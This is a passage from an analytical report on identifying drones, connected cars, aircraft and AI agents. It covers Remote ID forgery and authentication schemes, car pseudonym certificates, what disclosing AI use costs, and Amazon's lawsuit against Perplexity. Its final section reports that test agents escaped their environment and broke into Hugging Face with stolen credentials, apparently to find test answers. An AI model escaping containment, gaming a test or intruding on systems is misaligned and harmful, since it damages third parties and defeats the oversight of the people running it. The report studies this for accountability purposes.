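The court reasoned that people usually fly drones in the open, where others can see them. Recreational pilots made only about seven flights a month, lasting 94 minutes in total, so their broadcasts revealed little about the rest of their lives. The signal reached only about a mile, by Brennan's own estimate, and the rule did not authorise the government to store flight data for later searches. The court also relied on the fact that only the FAA could match a serial number to an owner, and only for aviation safety and security. It did not rule out future challenges to particular uses, such as continuous tracking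 of one pilot.

The limit on matching broadcasts to names lasted just over a year. Many more officials could then find out whom a broadcast belonged to, although the broadcast itself stayed the same. GAO reports that the FAA changed its data-sharing policy on 8 September 2023, eight days before operators had to comply with Remote ID. The FAA may now give registration details to federal, state, tribal, local or foreign agencies investigating a possible violation of any law they enforce, including civil law. It was also giving about 6,000 of its own inspectors and technicians access to the register.

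Remote ID's short range has not prevented large-scale data collection either. For ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), university researchers funded by the FAA worked with Remote ID companies that had sensors near airports. To find safety hazards, such as flights above the 400-foot limit, they analysed 5,171 flights between November 2023 and November 2024 and mapped where operators had stood. But a company with the same sensors could use the drones' fixed serial numbers to build a history of each drone and the places its pilot visits.

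### Harassment and compliance

The evidence that people use Remote ID to harass pilots is thin. DroneXL (2024) reports that a landowner with a gun confronted a man who was spraying insecticide on Texas cotton fields with a drone. The landowner had found the pilot through Remote ID and wrongly believed the drone was spying on him. The story comes from a single Reddit post, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common such confrontations are.

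Figures on compliance are also incomplete. DroneDJ (2024) reports that SkySafe, a drone-tracking company, found non-compliant identifiers on 43% of the Parrot drones it detected broadcasting Remote ID. Many older Parrot drones followed a French standard instead of the American one. The 43% figure excludes drones that broadcast nothing.

In December 2025, Jonathan Rupprecht, the aviation lawyer who argued Brennan's case, checked 7,459 registrations of drones from four manufacturers. Rupprecht Law found that 4,612 of them, or 62%, appeared non-compliant because their serial numbers didn't match an approved built-in system or add-on module. Rupprecht thinks many owners entered the wrong number. The count covers only one of the FAA's two drone registers, and some of these drones may broadcast correctly. But if a drone broadcasts a different number from the one registered, a police officer who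 looks it up may not find the owner.

Part 108, a planned rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, would require built-in Remote ID, according to Rupprecht. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December.

### How to stop forged drone broadcasts

US rules do not require a drone to prove that its Remote ID broadcast is genuine. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker with ordinary radio equipment could record an honest pilot's broadcast and replay it near a stadium during a flight ban, making the pilot appear to have broken the law. With the same equipment, a smuggler flying into a prison could broadcast an invented or copied number and appear compliant. Remote ID is therefore as vulnerable to cloning as a licence plate, and cloning it doesn't require making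 a physical copy.

The main industry standard includes an optional digital signature, but an observer needs an internet connection to check it. Signatures also take up space in very short messages. In Veara and colleagues' tests, producing one took 1.2 seconds, but a drone has to broadcast every second.

Their alternative, based on a method called TESLA, takes about 10 milliseconds and works by revealing each key late:

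1. Before the flight, the pilot's phone creates a chain of keys by repeatedly applying a one-way function. Anyone can compute K₀ from K₁, and K₁ from K₂, but nobody can feasibly go the other way. The phone sends K₀ to a trusted service and loads the later keys onto the drone.
2. The drone sends its first message with a short code computed from the message and K₁, which is still secret.
3. In the next interval, the drone reveals K₁. An observer applies the one-way function to it and checks that the result is the K₀ held by the service. The observer can then use K₁ to check the first message.

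By the time a forger hears K₁, receivers no longer accept new messages made with it. The drawbacks are a short delay and the need for a service that observers can trust.

The IETF, the standards body also working on Web Bot Auth, has published a different solution. Its drone protocols compute the drone's identifier from its public key, so someone who copies the identifier can't sign for it without the private key. The drone broadcasts a statement signed by its registry and periodically signs a list of codes computed from its recent messages, so one signature can cover several messages. An observer who has already stored the registry's public key can check all of this offline. The pilot can use a new identifier for each flight, which would make the identifier an authenticated session ID.

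Other designs are meant to combine proof with anonymity. *ARID* (Tedeschi, Sciancalepore and Di Pietro, 2021) gives drones temporary pseudonyms that only a trusted authority can trace. *A2RID* (Wisse et al., 2022) adapts group signatures and related methods so that an airport could check that a message came from a registered drone, but only the authority could find out which one. One version of *A2RID* needs more computation and the other more memory, and both ran on real drones within the one-second limit. *CAPSID* adds a custodian who must confirm that the legal conditions for identifying an operator have been met before the FAA gets the name.

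These three schemes focus on the operator's identity, so they would not have helped the pilot in Texas. *Selective Authenticated Pilot Location Disclosure for Remote ID-enabled Drones* (Tedeschi, Ganti and Sciancalepore, 2024) addresses his problem more directly by letting only selected receivers read the pilot's position. The police could still find him without the landowner being able to do so.

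According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), regulators have not adopted any of this as a standard, and observers can still follow a drone with a hidden identity by linking its positions over time. *P3CDA* (2026) notes that anonymous credentials demand a lot of computation and communication from small drones. Pseudonyms demand less of both, but a break-in at the server that manages them could expose every drone's pseudonyms and keys.

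### How connected cars change their names

A connected car broadcasts its position, speed and direction, typically ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. The messages need signatures because otherwise someone could send false messages from a nonexistent car braking ahead. But if a car always signed with the same certificate, every roadside receiver could recognize it as it passed, as a license plate reader does.

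*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) sets out a solution that carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation. It divides the work among several organisations so that none of them can track a car alone:

1. During manufacture, the car receives a long-term certificate, which it never broadcasts to other cars.
2. The car uses this certificate to request pseudonym certificates from a registration authority. The authority splits the request into many single ones and shuffles them with requests from other cars.
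3. Two linkage authorities each supply a secret number for every certificate, encrypted so that the registration authority can't read it.
4. A certificate authority combines the two numbers into a "linkage value", puts this in the certificate and signs it. It then encrypts the certificate for the car. It knows what is in the certificate but not which car will receive it.
5. The car downloads its certificates in batches and switches between them as it drives.

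In the standard design, a car has at least 20 certificates for each week, or at least 3,120 over three years. All 20 are valid throughout the week, so the car can change its identifier without requesting a new certificate each time.

The linkage values make it possible to cancel all of a car's certificates at once. Each linkage authority starts with a secret seed for the car and computes a new seed every week. In simplified form, for certificate number n:

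```
seed₁(week) = H(seed₁(week − 1))
part₁(week, n) = E(seed₁(week), n)
value(week, n) = part₁(week, n) XOR part₂(week, n)
```

H is a one-way function and E is encryption. The second authority computes part₂ in the same way from its own seed. XOR compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ, so if the two parts are 1011 and 0110, the certificate shows 1101. Neither linkage authority can recognise the certificate from its own part, because the other part could be anything.

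Suppose a faulty car broadcasts false positions and other cars report it. A misbehaviour authority asks the separate organisations to trace the certificate, then publishes the car's two seeds for the current week. Every other car can then compute the faulty car's linkage values and ignore its messages. If the car has 2,000 certificates left, covering 100 weeks, publishing these two seeds cancels them all. Nobody can run H backwards to get earlier seeds, so the car's journeys in previous weeks stay private. But if it keeps broadcasting, anyone can use the published seeds to follow it.

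*The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) explains that a misbehaving car can keep using its pseudonyms until other cars receive notice that they have been cancelled. It suggests making cars contact the authorities at least once a day, which limits how long a car can keep using old certificates. This would work less well for cars with a three-year supply of certificates.

A car that changes certificates can still be tracked. If it has 20 certificates and switches every five minutes, it starts reusing them after 100 minutes of driving, so receivers near the driver's home and office may pick up the same certificate twice in one week. According to *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), too few changes make tracking easier, while frequent changes strain the systems that store and distribute certificates.

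Tracking a car is even easier for someone who listens continuously. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves three metres between messages. If one certificate disappears and another appears three metres further along the same lane at the same speed, both almost certainly belong to the same car. Pseudonyms don't hide the licence plate, and they protect drivers mainly against someone with scattered receivers, who can't follow cars between them.

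The design has had little testing on American roads. In 2017, US regulators proposed requiring these radios in new cars, but they withdrew the proposal in 2023.

### Why private jets are easy to follow

Aircraft use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) to broadcast their position to air traffic controllers and other pilots. Each message contains a 24-bit address. *Classi-Fly* (2019) contrasts this address with the "squawk" codes that controllers assign. Controllers have only 4,096 squawk codes and reuse them, but the address is unique worldwide and a pilot cannot easily change it. Anyone can collect the messages with a cheap receiver or look them up on a tracking website.

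In the United States, a public formula links the address an aircraft normally broadcasts to the registration number painted on it. The FAA's public registry has traditionally listed the owner's name and postal address under that number. Wealthy owners often register a jet through a company or trust, but enthusiasts can still work out whose it is from where it flies.

Openness has some public benefits. In 2016, for example, BuzzFeed News used flight-tracking data to map surveillance flights by US government agencies. That investigation would have been much harder if every aircraft had been hidden from the public.

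The FAA has tried several ways to give aircraft owners more privacy. Flight-tracking companies that use its data must hide an aircraft if the owner asks, but websites that collect signals from volunteers' receivers don't have to. This problem was known by 2017, when *Analyzing Privacy Breaches in the Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS)* cited an article titled "Unencrypted ADS-B OUT Confounds Aircraft Blocking".

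Since 2020, owners have also been able to request a temporary address that the public registry doesn't link to the aircraft, though the FAA can still identify it. The aircraft needs a call sign from an outside company too, since its usual one may contain its registration number. The temporary address works only in US airspace and stays the same until the owner obtains another and has it programmed into the aircraft. An observer who sees the aircraft land, or notices a new address on flights from its usual airport, can identify it again. Jack Sweeney, a student who posted the flights of Elon Musk's jet, kept tracking it after it began using a temporary address.

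In 2024 Congress told the FAA to let private aircraft owners withhold their personal details from the public registry, and the FAA began accepting online requests in March 2025. This makes it harder to identify an unfamiliar aircraft, but people who already know who owns a jet can still follow it. Old copies of the registry also still circulate.

ADS-B has no built-in protection against forgery. *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic, 2013) surveyed published attacks and possible defences before the system became mandatory in most airspace. *CABBA* (2023) proposed an authenticated version compatible with existing equipment. Replacing the basic protocol is difficult because aircraft and ground stations worldwide have to be able to exchange messages. Controllers can check a suspicious position against radar, but a hobbyist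 with one receiver usually can't.

### How the three systems compare

| | US drones | Connected cars (US design) | Aircraft in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the signal | Anyone with a phone within about a mile | Anyone nearby with a suitable radio | Anyone with a receiver or access to a tracking website |
| Who can match it to a person | The FAA, which can tell other agencies; a stranger can also walk up to the pilot | No organisation alone; several would have to combine records | Often anyone, unless the owner has hidden the registry entry |
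| What a forger needs | Ordinary radio equipment | Keys from a valid car | Radio equipment, though radar can expose the fake |
| What changed after objections | The FAA dropped internet reporting, but later widened access to names | Designers included pseudonyms from the start | Temporary addresses and, later, withheld registry details |

Drones, cars and aircraft broadcast openly partly because others nearby need to avoid a collision and have no time to request information first. A website can wait for an AI agent to answer a challenge, so this reason for a mark that everyone can read mostly doesn't apply to agents.

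Changing pseudonyms could also protect agents better than it protects cars. A listener can find a car again after it changes certificates because it is still on the same stretch of road, but an agent leaves no visible path from one website to the next.

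## Who is harmed when agents are visibly marked?

A visible mark can harm people by revealing who or where they are. Vehicle registers helped stalkers find drivers, and drone broadcasts show strangers where the pilot is standing. A mark that discloses only that the agent is an AI reveals neither, but it can still do harm because people often treat an AI worse once they know what it is. For example, a restaurant may hang up when an agent calls.

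Visibly marking an agent could harm the machine itself, the principal it acts for, the business that deploys it, and people mistaken for bots. The evidence is strongest for businesses, which sell less when their agents disclose that they are AI, and for principals, who get less cooperation from other people. People do attack machines, but this mainly costs the owners money, and the attackers rarely need a label to recognise their target.

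### Why Volvo left its test cars unmarked

In October 2016 Volvo said that its first self-driving test cars on British roads would be unmarked. Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* reports that the company planned to put 100 of them on the road by 2018, and that they would look the same as its ordinary cars. According to TechSpot, Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, was "pretty sure" that people would brake hard in front of a marked car or put themselves in its way. They would have little to fear, since the car would obey the rules of the road and would not respond aggressively.

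A London School of Economics survey of nearly 12,000 drivers across Europe, published that month, supported him, suggesting that aggressive drivers would see self-driving cars as easy targets. One participant planned to overtake them all the time because they would stick to the rules. But the survey recorded what people expected to do, and hardly any of them had encountered a self-driving car. Coelingh said he did not know how or how much a marking would change other drivers' behaviour, and thought it would be interesting to compare marked cars with unmarked ones. Volvo made its decision as a precaution, before anyone had run that comparison.

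*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports that 86% of 4,860 people surveyed in Britain at the end of 2021 agreed that "it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself", compared with only 46% of 80 experts. The public respondents came from a commercial survey panel and the experts were people the researchers could easily reach, so neither figure is exact, but a gap of 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

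Jack Stilgoe, who led the project, has explained that the two groups might differ because an engineer may think only the vehicle's behaviour matters, while other people want to know who or what is in control. The mapping company HERE (2022) quotes his example of a pedestrian crossing, where a pedestrian looks for eye contact and a driver may wave her across. If nobody is driving, she needs to know that no wave will come. HERE also sets out the argument, based on consent, that people who share a road with an experimental vehicle are part of the experiment and should be able to tell that they are.

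The same article lists arguments against labels. Drivers who recognise a test car may behave differently around it, which spoils the data it collects. A label might also imply that other drivers, not the manufacturer, are responsible for avoiding a collision. In Space Daily's *UK public want self-driving cars to be labelled*, Stilgoe acknowledges that some developers share Volvo's fear that road users will take advantage of labelled cars. In the survey, 77% wanted self-driving vehicles to drive more cautiously than people do. That could make the problem worse, because the participant who planned to overtake them was counting on their caution.

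### Does the label attract the abuse, or the machine?

Early field tests found less bullying than Volvo feared. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so the car seemed to drive itself, and watched 67 people encounter it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People noticed that the car had no visible driver but mostly dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out.

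Drivers may take advantage of automated cars more than pedestrians do. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested drivers on Dutch roads with a car that looked automated but had a human driver. Drivers pulled out into smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and cut in closer after overtaking it. The effect was stronger when the researchers had told them good things about the technology. This partly supports the London survey, though the study had only 18 participants, and drivers who trust a car to brake are not necessarily bullying it.

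The serious attacks have been on cars that are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. *The New York Times* reported in December 2018 that people in Chandler, Arizona, had attacked test vehicles run by Waymo, Google's sister company, nearly two dozen times in two years, including by throwing rocks and slashing tyres. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car, and in June 2025 people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles. Waymo's cars carry large sensors on the roof and often have nobody in the driver's seat, so painting out the logo would not have hidden them. Delivery robots are even more conspicuous, and *Business Insider* reported in 2018 that passers-by sometimes kicked Starship's robots.

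None of these cases isolates the effect of a label, but they suggest that being recognisable as a machine is enough to attract abuse. HERE expects the sensors on self-driving cars to shrink until the cars look like any others from a distance, and a label would then be the main way to recognise them. Most software agents are already in this position, so their own disclosure is often the only reason people have to treat them differently.

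A burned car costs its owner money, but abuse can also harm the principal. In September 2024 two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car would not drive at them, so she could not get away. The men exploited the car's known caution, much as the drivers in the London survey said they would.

### What disclosure costs a business

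The most cited figure on this subject is a 79.7% drop in purchases when a sales chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation began, compared with when it did not disclose this. The figure comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong et al., 2019), a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

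The chatbot gave the same sales pitch in both cases. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the caller less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure did less damage when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

That last result suggested that the penalty might shrink as people got used to AI. The 2026 experiment with Chinese truck drivers, described earlier, found a drop of only about 11%, but it measured responses, not purchases. A driver also has more reason to listen to a freight platform he works with than to a company selling loans. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how fast attitudes have changed, but it does mean that a business can't assume it will lose four-fifths of its sales by obeying a disclosure law.

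A business that loses sales because its chatbot is marked may not have a legitimate complaint. If a customer would buy a loan only if she thought a person was recommending it, the lost sale reflects her own preference, and the company could have made it only by not telling her she was talking to a chatbot. Disclosure does more harm to society when the customer misses advice that would have benefited her, but sales figures don't distinguish the two cases.

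### What it costs the person behind the agent

Principals face a similar disadvantage when their agents deal with other people. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a human or a bot. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain at the other's expense by refusing to cooperate. Some participants were told the truth about whether their partner was human, and others were told a lie. Participants cooperated more with bots presented as human than with real humans. Disclosing that the partner was a bot eliminated this advantage, and participants remained biased against bots even after many rounds in which the bot had cooperated.

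That bot played for itself, whereas an AI agent usually acts for someone. A later experiment came closer to this situation. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak and colleagues had 3,552 people play several economic games in which ChatGPT might make the other player's decisions. When participants knew ChatGPT was deciding, they were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, even though it was acting for a person. When they were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI, they behaved as they did towards people. Participants were also more willing to hand their own decisions to ChatGPT if nobody would find out.

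The 2025 results confirm the 2019 ones with a modern model, and also show that suspecting an AI might be involved did no damage, while being certain of it did. A perceivable label gives every counterparty that certainty. If agents disclose only when asked, a principal faces the penalty only with those who ask. But those who don't ask lose something, because they cooperate with a machine without having decided to.

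The size of the penalty probably varies with culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) compared participants in the United States and Japan. Americans took advantage of a cooperative AI more readily than of a cooperative human, while Japanese participants treated the two much the same.

### Must a shopping agent tell the shop what it is?

This question is central to Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account, look for products and place orders while presenting itself as Chrome.

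Amazon's lawyer set out the case for identification in a letter of October 2025, Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist*. Amazon's terms require agents to act transparently, and the letter gives several reasons:

- Amazon wants to monitor agents and restrict those that create security risks. Researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant and steal data.
- An agent may miss the best price or delivery option. Comet, for example, did not offer customers the chance to add a product to a delivery already on its way.
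- Amazon cannot discuss problems with a provider whose agent it cannot recognise.

The letter also accuses Perplexity of evasion. Amazon says it blocked Comet in August 2025, and that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the block. In its lawsuit that November, Amazon called this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user, Storyboard18 reports. On this view, a customer doesn't have to explain herself when she enters a shop, so her assistant shouldn't have to either. Perplexity also claims that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

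Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* sides with the user. The technical analysis argues that customers who use Comet on Amazon have deliberately replaced the shopping experience Amazon designed with an agent that can ignore sponsored products and rank the rest as they like. Sending Chrome's name for compatibility is also common, and the browsers Vivaldi and Brave mostly do it too. The analysis adds that Amazon's argument isn't specific to AI. A website could use the same reasoning to ban ad blockers and then sue the maker of any browser that hid one.

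Compatibility explains why a new browser would use Chrome's name, but not why its developer would release a new version the day after a block, as Amazon says happened. Amazon's reasons also have a weakness, because knowing that a visitor is an agent doesn't make the agent harder to hijack. It does let Amazon block the agent, whether to protect customers' data or its own advertising revenue.

#### What the courts have decided

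A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, though it never took effect because of the appeal, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains the court's reasoning step by step:

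1. "Whoever" means a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person".
2. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon.
3. The user therefore accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity does not.

The court also thought Amazon's reading of the Act could make users criminals for browsing with an AI. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed this and said big companies too often use the Act to bully developers of tools that help users.

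The ruling does not settle whether an agent must identify itself. Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and the court did not hold that Perplexity was entitled to refuse. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. An agent that contacted Amazon from its provider's own servers might fall under the Act. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

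MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, so the August opinion stands. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes that opinion's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A day earlier, it had begun to block Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer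 relationship when an agent does the buying.

Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Providers can enforce those decisions much more easily when agents identify themselves. But Amazon blocked Muse even though it did not identify itself, so being unmarked did not protect Muse's users from exclusion for long.

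### What a website can do to an agent it recognises

A website that recognises an agent can also let it in and treat it worse than it treats people. It could show the agent higher prices, leave out the cheaper options, or put text on the page that is meant to change the agent's choice. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel that wants to sell a suite to someone whose agent is looking for the cheapest room. The principal may not notice this treatment, whereas they would know something had gone wrong if the website refused the agent.

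Hotels can lie to human visitors too, and according to the article, misleading a person's agent is not very different from lying to her. But the deception is easier to hide when the agent declares itself. If the site shows the false version only to declared agents, the principal sees normal prices when she checks for herself, and so does a consumer inspector with an ordinary browser.

This harm falls entirely on the principal, who pays for the suite. Someone could expose it by sending the same request with and without a mark and comparing the responses, which is another use for the research with unmarked agents discussed in the section on disclosure laws.

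### Blocking and abuse on social media

On social media, a label lets people avoid an AI account before they have read anything it posted. One such account, astral100, helped write a specification for labelling AI agents and is itself labelled. The specification requires fields for whether the account is an AI, who operates it and what it can do. In a later post, the account says that what followed included users blocking labelled accounts on sight, services flagging AI content so that software can suppress it, and slurs such as "clanker" and "wireback".

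The post argues that spam is a problem of behaviour. A person who replies to every thread is as annoying as an agent that does, yet only the agent gets a mandatory label, while the person is muted. The post compares this rule to systems that force a group of people to identify themselves, though it acknowledges that the stakes and history are very different. It also acknowledges that tools aimed at behaviour may not cope with the number of agents, and that a voluntary label might fail if enough bad actors refuse it.

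One account's post can illustrate the problem, but it doesn't show how many people block labelled accounts, or whether they would have blocked the same accounts for what they posted. The argument for judging accounts by their behaviour also leaves out scale. A person can disrupt only as many threads as she has time to read, but one operator can run thousands of agents, and a reader who mutes them one at a time can't keep up.

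Any harm to the account itself depends on whether it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. If it has no experiences and nothing matters to it, a slur aimed at it does not wrong it. The account's complaint about its own "othering" does not settle this, because language models learn from a lot of human writing about exclusion, and a model could write such a passage whether or not it experienced anything.

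Marking wrongs an AI agent only if the agent has interests and a label sets them back. Both are open questions, and even an agent with moral status might be indifferent to being blocked. The other three victims lose something whatever the answers are. For example, the operator of a blocked account loses an audience, and a vandalised delivery robot needs repairs.

### People mistaken for bots

People mistaken for machines are the easiest victims to overlook. Suppose a restaurant gets 100 calls, ten from AI agents, and the owner hangs up on every caller who sounds like a bot. The judges in *Human or Machine?*, described earlier, caught 84% of the machines but misjudged about 30% of the human dialogues. With the same accuracy, the owner would hang up on about eight agents and 27 people.

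A perceivable label on agents would protect those 27 callers, because the owner could hang up on the ten agents that disclosed what they were and stop guessing about the rest. The benefit grows as more agents comply. Disclosure on request works less well for these callers, because a person who truthfully denies being an agent can't prove it over the phone, as the call by Google's Irish-accented employee showed.

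Labels help less when the operators of most concern don't label their bots, because somebody then has to look for unlabelled bots and may mistake a person for one. In April 2018, after a nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, the British government named a Twitter account called Ian56789 as a Russian bot. The man who ran it could answer the accusation only by showing his face on Sky News, the kind of exposure that critics of bot-labelling laws predicted.

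Software makes such mistakes on a large scale. Gallwitz and Kreil, in *The Rise and Fall of 'Social Bot' Research*, checked a bot-detection tool that many academic studies had relied on. In April 2018, the tool rated 47% of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter as more likely to be bots than people. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven AI-text detectors on human-written essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays by foreign learners of English, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren.

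Both tools are old now, but the reason for the second result probably still applies. The detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and someone writing in her third language has fewer words to choose from. People who read from a script at work, or who speak through a voice synthesiser because of a disability, could face the same suspicion on the phone.

A person mistaken for a bot probably also suffers the penalties that the experiments found, because participants reacted to what they believed about their partner. A customer who believes that a human saleswoman is a chatbot is likely to be just as curt with her.

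### When may a counterparty treat an agent differently?

People can lose out in these cases without being wronged. Dave Strauss has no duty to take restaurant bookings from software, and he may have good reasons not to. An agent may be unable to answer a question about allergies, and a diner who made no effort to book may be less likely to turn up. A label lets him refuse agents' bookings for those reasons. A diner who loses a table this way was not owed it, provided that she can still phone the restaurant herself.

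The law professor Eric Goldman finds the question hard for websites too. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he asks why the law should not back Amazon when it has made its wishes clear. Website operators need some power to refuse access, if only to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need. If every site could impose binding conditions on browsing, ordinary users would risk legal trouble whenever they failed to check that they were allowed in. The court's footnote on terms of service leaves this risk open, since it points Amazon towards its own customers.

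What a counterparty does with the information matters more than whether the agent loses by it:

| What the counterparty does | Does it wrong anyone? |
|---|---|
| A reader filters AI accounts out of her feed | No. Nobody owes an account an audience |
| A ticket site limits how many tickets an agent can buy | Probably not, if the limit keeps tickets available to other people |
| A restaurant refuses bookings from agents | Usually not, if diners can easily book another way |
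| A very large shop refuses agents that skip its adverts | Disputed. The shop may choose its terms, but customers have few equal alternatives |
| A hotel shows agents false prices | Yes. It deceives the principal |
| A driver brakes hard in front of a self-driving car | Yes. It endangers the passengers and anyone behind |

Refusing to deal with an agent is hardest to justify when the person using it has no other way to get the service. Educated Guesswork notes that people who browse with assistive technology have never had to ask a website's permission. A deaf person might use an agent to call a restaurant that takes bookings only by phone, and a blind person might use one to navigate a shop's cluttered website. If the agent discloses only that it is an AI, a restaurant owner who hangs up can't know that he is turning away a disabled customer. She could have the agent explain, but then she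 has to tell a stranger about her disability to book a table, when other diners only have to give a name. An online booking form would let her book without disclosing her disability, and the owner could still refuse calls from agents.

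## What can be done about agents that neither carry a mark nor hold a credential?

Marks and credentials both depend on cooperation. An operator who wants to stay unidentified can leave the mark off, and an agent without a credential can still use every website that doesn't ask for one. Investigators can sometimes trace such agents afterwards, but this takes time and some luck. Websites can challenge every unidentified visitor, but this means challenging many people. Acting through the companies that agents depend on, such as AI providers and phone carriers, usually works better, although it misses agents that people run on their own computers.

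### How many agents go unidentified?

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025:

- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.
- 7 published a stable user-agent string and a range of IP addresses, which websites could use to check them.
- 6 used a string like Chrome's and a home or local internet address, so their visits looked like a person's.
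- Only one, ChatGPT's agent, signed its requests.

The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are even though their documents don't mention it. Identification has also improved since then, because Google and Amazon now sign some agent requests and the EU's disclosure rules have taken effect. But some developers treat hiding as a selling point. One of the 30 products, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

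Nobody can count undeclared agents reliably, because a firm can count only the ones it detects. HUMAN Security's October data gives some idea of the scale. Most of the agent requests in it came from Muse, and if Amazon is right that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, those requests were undeclared, though HUMAN still recognised them.

These figures cover well-known products. Anyone can also build an agent on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for download. The operator can leave out any watermark, sign nothing and tell the agent to say it is human. No provider keeps a record of what the agent does.

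### Tracing the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. They carried no mark that led back to OpenAI, so the case shows what tracing agents involves without one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents under test, but staff let the test continue |
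| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents, but it sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

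Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company learned what the attacker had done but not who it was. On 16 July it still did not know which model was involved, or even whether it was an open-weight model or one hosted by a provider. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive suspected a leading AI lab only because the agent was so sophisticated.

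The break-in was traced to the agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same details. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, which was in effect an accidental mark left by the agents.

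A deliberate mark might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI within minutes, but it probably would not have survived. The agents worked partly through other people's accounts and servers, so a signature added by OpenAI's network might never have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI also had little reason to sign the agents' web requests, since it had not meant them to have open internet access. Asking for a credential would not have helped much either, because Hugging Face already restricted access to these systems and the agents used stolen login details.

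An earlier response inside OpenAI would have helped more. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team had already seen agents going online without permission a month before the June alert. A quicker way to compare evidence might also have helped, because when the companies were in touch on 17 July, OpenAI still thought it might be a victim.

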